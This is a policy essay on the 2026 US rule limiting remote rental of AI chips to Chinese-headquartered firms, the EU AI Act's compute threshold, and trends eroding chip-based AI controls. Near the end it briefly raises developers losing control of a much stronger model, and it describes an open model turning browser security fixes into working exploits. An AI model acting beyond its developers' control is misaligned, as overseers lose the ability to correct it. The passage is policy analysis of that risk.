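The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 and added licences for chip sales to five countries also limits renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the rule, using the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because an executive order requires that term. The rule controls a chip according to how the data centre will use it, and does not classify renting out the chip as an export.

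A seller now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS decides case by case whether to grant a licence.

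The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian data centre bought its GPUs to serve local hospitals and later wants to rent them to a Chinese AI developer, its owner or operator needs a licence first. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement applies even if the owner or operator had no part in the original purchase, and even if the chips have been built into a foreign-made server.

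The headquarters test covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company but not the Shanghai office of a French one. It apparently would not cover a start-up that has no parent in China and whose Chinese founders have moved its headquarters to Singapore. However, the rule also requires data centres and chip sellers to investigate any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, so a large Chinese shareholder should at least prompt questions.

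### How much computing power is "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100's TPP is 15,832, based on its ordinary 8-bit speed. (Nvidia also advertises double that speed, but only for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, and the export rules ignore this shortcut.) The threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre could therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s without a licence, or about 95 servers of eight chips each. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the limit is 333 chips, or about 42 servers.

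At the rate used earlier for GPT-4, 757 H100s would take just over two years to train a model of that size. The limit thus allows more than enough computing power for ordinary business software and university research, and enough for some serious AI work.

An operator can't avoid the limit by putting 700 H100s in each of two connected buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But a customer could try renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. It would then have 7,000, more than nine times the limit, and perhaps none of the operators would need a licence. Slow connections between the sites would hamper a single large training run but would hardly matter for answering users' questions or running many small experiments.

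"Commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products or videos to show people, don't need a licence. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. But a customer can switch the same GPUs from recommending videos to training a language model within a day. An operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, which it often can't see.

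Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions" and so risk losing their supply of new chips. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, only four weeks before the licence deadline, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

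### The case for the rule

BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A Chinese company already needs a licence to buy the chips, so it would make little sense to let it rent thousands of them without one. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) makes the same argument for a remote-access bill, which it says would close "a dangerous loophole".

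The rule also makes data-centre operators responsible for checking, and they have far more to lose than a smuggler's shell company. Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). This warning from their main supplier may influence operators as much as the rule does.

### Objections

Limiting rentals could lose Nvidia business, because Chinese customers pay for a share of the data centres in South-East Asia and some of that money reaches the company. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* predicted that legislation on remote access would also limit innovation in the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the earlier Diffusion Rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that it covered mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster (SIA, 2025).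 The new limit on renting is much narrower on both counts, with an exemption for recommender systems and a size threshold. Identity checks still cost money, and honest customers have to go through them too.

BIS's legal authority over rented chips is uncertain. It told companies twice that cloud computing was outside its rules, and the Wiley Rein guide finds that the new rule narrows this position but doesn't entirely overturn it. BIS has a stronger legal case for new shipments, because it has long restricted exports based on what the buyer will do with the goods. Its case is weaker for chips that have been in the same building for two years and only have a new user. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Supporters of the bill have also said for years that the law contains a loophole, and a company fighting a penalty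 could quote them.

The government also wrote the rule in an unusual way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This doesn't make the rule unlawful, but BIS's officials must interpret and enforce a text that others drafted.

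**Enforcement abroad.** Foreign companies hold the customer records that would reveal a violation, and BIS has few inspectors in their countries. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports. Singapore and Malaysia have reason to take this threat seriously, but a government can only stop evasion it knows about. BIS would probably learn of many violations only from a competitor, a former employee or an intelligence agency.

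**Chinese clouds.** A Chinese developer that can't rent chips in Malaysia can rent them at home from a cloud company that uses Chinese chips, or Nvidia chips bought under licence. A data centre in Malaysia might also install Chinese chips to avoid the American rules. How many developers and data centres switch depends on how good Chinese chips are and how many Chinese factories can make. There may be little spare capacity for the largest training runs, in which case the rule would hold developers back for a while. For smaller jobs, it may mostly redirect their spending.

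The weakest point in the American position is its inconsistency. The government has approved sales of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China, yet it requires a licence before a foreign data centre rents out 758 H100s. If Washington is willing to let a Chinese company use a given amount of computing power, it keeps more control by licensing the rental than the sale, because a rented chip in Malaysia, for example, stays with an operator that can cut the customer off. The new rule makes rental licences possible, but it is too early to tell how readily BIS will grant them.

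### What Congress may add

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote use. BIS could then license remote access and penalize violations, as it does for exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that this power would apply where using an item remotely "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

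The bill would also clarify that export law covers some foreign use of computers inside the United States, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The November rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to restrict a chip that an American company buys and installs in a Virginia data centre. If so, a Chinese developer could rent 1,000 H100s there without the licence that a Malaysian operator would need.

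A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but never received a Senate vote. The House passed the current bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill the previous month, and the Senate sent it to the Banking Committee (U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). In February, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged the Senate to prioritize the legislation. The House bill was still in the same committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*.

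The annual defence bill may require licences for remote access before BIS's rule does. McGuire says the bill includes such a requirement, but on December 9 it was still awaiting votes in both chambers. If Congress passes it, BIS would have a firmer legal basis for its rule and less freedom to withdraw it.

### Rules based on the size of a training run

Other laws apply according to how much computation went into a model, whoever owns the chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, and adequately secure the model and the hardware it runs on. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the amount of training computation suggests, and the Commission can apply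 the same duties to a model that it considers dangerous even if training took less computation.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Who has to come forward | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule | Combined speed of the chips provided | 12,000,000 TPP | Chip seller or data centre | In force |
| EU AI Act | Operations in the whole training run | 10²⁵ FLOP | Model developer | In force |
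| US order of October 2023 | Operations in the whole training run | 10²⁶ FLOP | Model developer | Revoked in January 2025 |

A customer can stay below the American limit and still cross the European one by running its chips for longer. At GPT-4's rate, 757 H100s would reach the European limit of 10²⁵ operations in about 382 days. However, a company that rents 2,000 H100s for an afternoon exceeds the American limit without training anything large.

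The American threshold is easier to apply, since an operator knows how many chips it has provided, but it may be wrong about who is using them. The EU usually knows who the developer is and has to take its word for the number. Developers can estimate the total from their model with a common approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of weights, and D the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9×10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over, and the developer could avoid the extra duties by leaving a small part of its data out of the total it reported.

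The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine a developer that gives false information, but it has no instrument that measures the training run. A cloud company's bills could provide a partial check, because they come from someone other than the developer. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.4 million chip-hours even if every H100 ran constantly at its top 8-bit speed, so a developer that used fewer can't have crossed it. At GPT-4's slower rate, it would take about 7 million.

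A bill for 10 million chip-hours would not prove the opposite, since the developer may have spent most of them on failed experiments or on answering customers' questions. The check also works only if the regulator has every bill. A developer that splits its training among several providers, or does part of it on its own chips, can show the regulator an accurate bill that covers only part of the training.

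## How long can control over chips limit AI?

Export rules, on-chip limits and treaty inspections depend on two conditions: powerful AI needs many advanced chips, and few companies can make them. Five developments are weakening these conditions. Developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, and they can spread training across distant sites. Anyone can download strong models. China is making more of its own AI chips, and buyers already own millions of chips without the proposed security features. Belfield, who wants to build international institutions around chip access, conceded in 2024 that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly.

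### The same ability from less computing power

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

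The 13-fold yearly drop that Roodman and Bye measured is in the cost of running a finished model, not in the computing power needed to train one. The cost of running a model depends on how many operations each answer takes, what an operation costs, and how much profit the seller adds. All three can fall while training needs as much computing power as before. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Competition also cuts profits. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium.

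Developers can reduce the computing power needed to run a model by using more to train it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9×10²³ operations. Training one with 20 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens takes about 9.6×10²³. The smaller model might perform about as well and would need less than a third as much computing power to run, but over 60% more to train. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* notes that developers of recent downloadable models have used about 20 times more data per weight than would minimise the computing power used in training.

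*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length use more tokens, which outweighed the drop in the price of each token.

Estimates of training efficiency are much less certain, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used and models soon reach top scores on the tests that would allow comparisons over many years. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that amount to a gain of roughly three- or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its much higher figure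 by giving subjective weights to different levels of ability.

The range matters a great deal for any rule with a fixed threshold. Suppose a model today needs 20,000 H100s for a month of training, as GPT-4 would. The table shows how soon a developer could train an equally capable model in a month on 757 H100s, the most that a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a US licence.

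| Yearly gain in training efficiency | H100s needed after two years | Time until 757 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5,000 | 4.7 years |
| 10-fold | 200 | 17 months |
| 50-fold | 8 | 10 months |

Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would soon cover ordinary users. Ansari cites research finding that thresholds low enough to stop attacks with small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

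### Why the largest buyers stay ahead

Efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that if two developers adopt the same improvement, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold. Leading developers have used efficiency gains to train more capable models, and the computing power used to train frontier language models has still grown fivefold a year since 2020. Some improvements also help more in larger training runs. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

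A developer with fewer chips can try to come up with better ideas, copy its rivals' ideas, or train on the answers of a rival's stronger model (distillation). Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of these. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a PhD-level science exam, but smaller models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion weights and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The evidence on distillation is thin, though, and a breakthrough by a smaller company could prove this forecast wrong.

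Chips also determine how many copies of a model can run at once. If each copy becomes 13 times cheaper to run, everyone can run 13 times as many, but a company with ten times as many chips as its rival can still run ten times as many copies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly two billion AI agents if they run on cheap models. A developer that puts millions of copies to work on AI research might increase its lead even if its advantage in chips stayed the same. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that falling running costs are one reason downloadable models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to.

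Access to chips may still decide who develops the most advanced AI first and who can use it on a large scale. This is the best argument for continuing to control chips, though it applies only to who is ahead.

### Yesterday's frontier in many hands

A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only a model that is good enough for the job. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of overall ability. The lag in cyber skills was six or seven months in October. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes the gap as moving in cycles, in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead and others work out how.

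In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a downloadable model that rivals leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists its size as 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a copy would fill the memory of 35 H100s, or five ordinary servers. A data centre could run 21 copies on 757 H100s, and each copy can answer many users at once. Smaller models need fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best models that could run on a single consumer graphics card in 2025 trailed the frontier by a year or less.

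Epoch AI researchers demonstrated the danger in October 2026 with GLM-5.3, another downloadable Chinese model. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the update. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. An attacker could afford that without owning any AI chips, by renting a few for a short time.

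Chip controls can still slow this process, because Moonshot needs a large cluster to train its next model and a shortage of chips may delay the release. Controls also limit an attacker who needs to run a huge number of copies. But they can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### Training on scattered chips

A large cluster is easy to find, but newer training methods exchange updates so rarely that the chips can be far apart. Ansari cites research on large-scale training with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and start-ups that had trained models of up to 10 billion weights across several continents. Training a 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens would take 6×10²² operations, about 1/330 of the total for GPT-4. Later projects may well be larger.

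Ansari cites a calculation in which the training of BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, is split into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. A developer could spread these jobs among cloud companies to avoid notice. If volunteers do the training on their own machines, there is no single operator that a regulator can order to stop. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over practically all computers. Ansari thinks frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if methods for distributing it keep improving.

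However, spreading chips out doesn't reduce the number a developer needs. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. A developer would need 15,000 sites to match it if each had 100 H100s, few enough to escape detection by satellite. A training run the size of GPT-4's would need only 200 such sites for a month, or somewhat longer with slow connections. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for treaty inspectors looking for medium-sized runs, and for schemes that limit the links between chips. It weakens controls on who can buy chips much less.

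### China's own chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output will come to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Other Chinese designers will add to China's total.

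The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and has designed one version of its newest chip to work with a slower kind. If it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

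By then the weakness of the chips themselves will matter more. Export controls deny Chinese factories the most advanced lithography machines, so TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as they can. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip to use this technique is due in 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then.

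American policy could ease China's chip shortage faster than Chinese engineering could. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Washington has approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips. If all were H200s, they would roughly equal Huawei's entire 2026 output.

Huawei could supply many chips even while far behind Nvidia. On paper, 880,000 H100-equivalents could make up 44 clusters, each able to train a model of GPT-4's size in a month, although Huawei's less mature software would lower the real number. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia already has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-weight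 model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

China's own chips, however slow, will not contain American licence checks or location software. Using a game-theoretic model of the chip trade, Ansari finds that strict export controls may even lead China to have plenty of these chips sooner. A treaty could still cover them if Beijing required the same features as Washington. That would take cooperation between the two governments, whereas the United States and its allies can now impose conditions without China's agreement.

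### The chips already sold

Nvidia alone will have sold about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the world's stock is now well above the 15 million that Epoch AI estimated earlier. None of those chips has the limits researchers have proposed.

Supporters can reply that old chips soon become a small part of the total. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, the share *s* that today's chips make up after *t* years is:

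s = 1 / 2.5ᵗ

If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, today's chips would make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and under 3% after four, even if none of them wore out. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, they would still make up 20% after four years.

Unprotected chips should be counted as of the date secure chips go on sale, since every chip sold before then lacks the new features. If companies started now, on-chip limits might be ready as early as mid-2028 or as late as the end of 2030. Even if the stock were only 23 million H100-equivalents today, growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring the unprotected total to about 90 million by mid-2028 and 900 million by the end of 2030. Taking four years to develop the limits would therefore leave ten times as many unprotected chips as taking eighteen months.

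Old chips will still exist even as their share shrinks. Today's stock could form at least 1,150 clusters, each as powerful as 20,000 H100s, and better training methods will make each cluster more useful. New firmware could add licences or location checks to some of these chips, but only if their owners cooperate.

### Build now, or work on something else?

Secure chips take a long time to develop and spread, and the power to insist on them may not last, a problem Ansari calls a narrowing window. Even if companies started now, secure chips would not be common until between 2032 and 2034. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will stay behind runs only to 2030. The first secure chips could therefore arrive while buyers have few alternatives, but they would become common in years for which nobody has a reliable forecast. If comparable chips without limits were on sale by then, buyers could switch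 to them.

Ansari concludes that work should start now, with priority for on-chip metering, proofs of training, FlexHEG and hardware licences. The growing stock of unprotected chips is a good reason to do so. If governments wait until they need the mechanisms, it will also be too late to develop them. Governments could pay for prototypes and try to break them before deciding whether to use the mechanisms, and a manufacturer could include a tested feature without switching it on.

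Critics draw the opposite lesson from the same trends. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that the relationship between computing power and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. If so, governments should focus on measures that work whatever chips people have. They could test what models can do, regardless of how much the models cost to train. Software companies could shorten the time between publishing a security fix and delivering it, which would have removed the opportunity in the Firefox case. Laboratories that make DNA to order could check whether customers request parts of a dangerous virus.

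These measures deal with dangers that somebody has already identified, and do little about a developer that loses control of a new and much stronger model or a government that secretly trains one. Those dangers arise at the frontier, where the number of chips still matters most, so the case for developing secure chips is strongest there. Developing them also wouldn't take much away from the other measures, since chip designers and browser engineers are mostly different people, and the two programmes compete more for money and political attention than for staff.

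The critics are right about priorities for harm that a single copy of a model can do. At the current lag, anyone can download a model with a given ability four to seven months after a closed model gains it. Defenders can use the closed model during those months to find and repair weaknesses, but this helps only if the repairs reach users before then.
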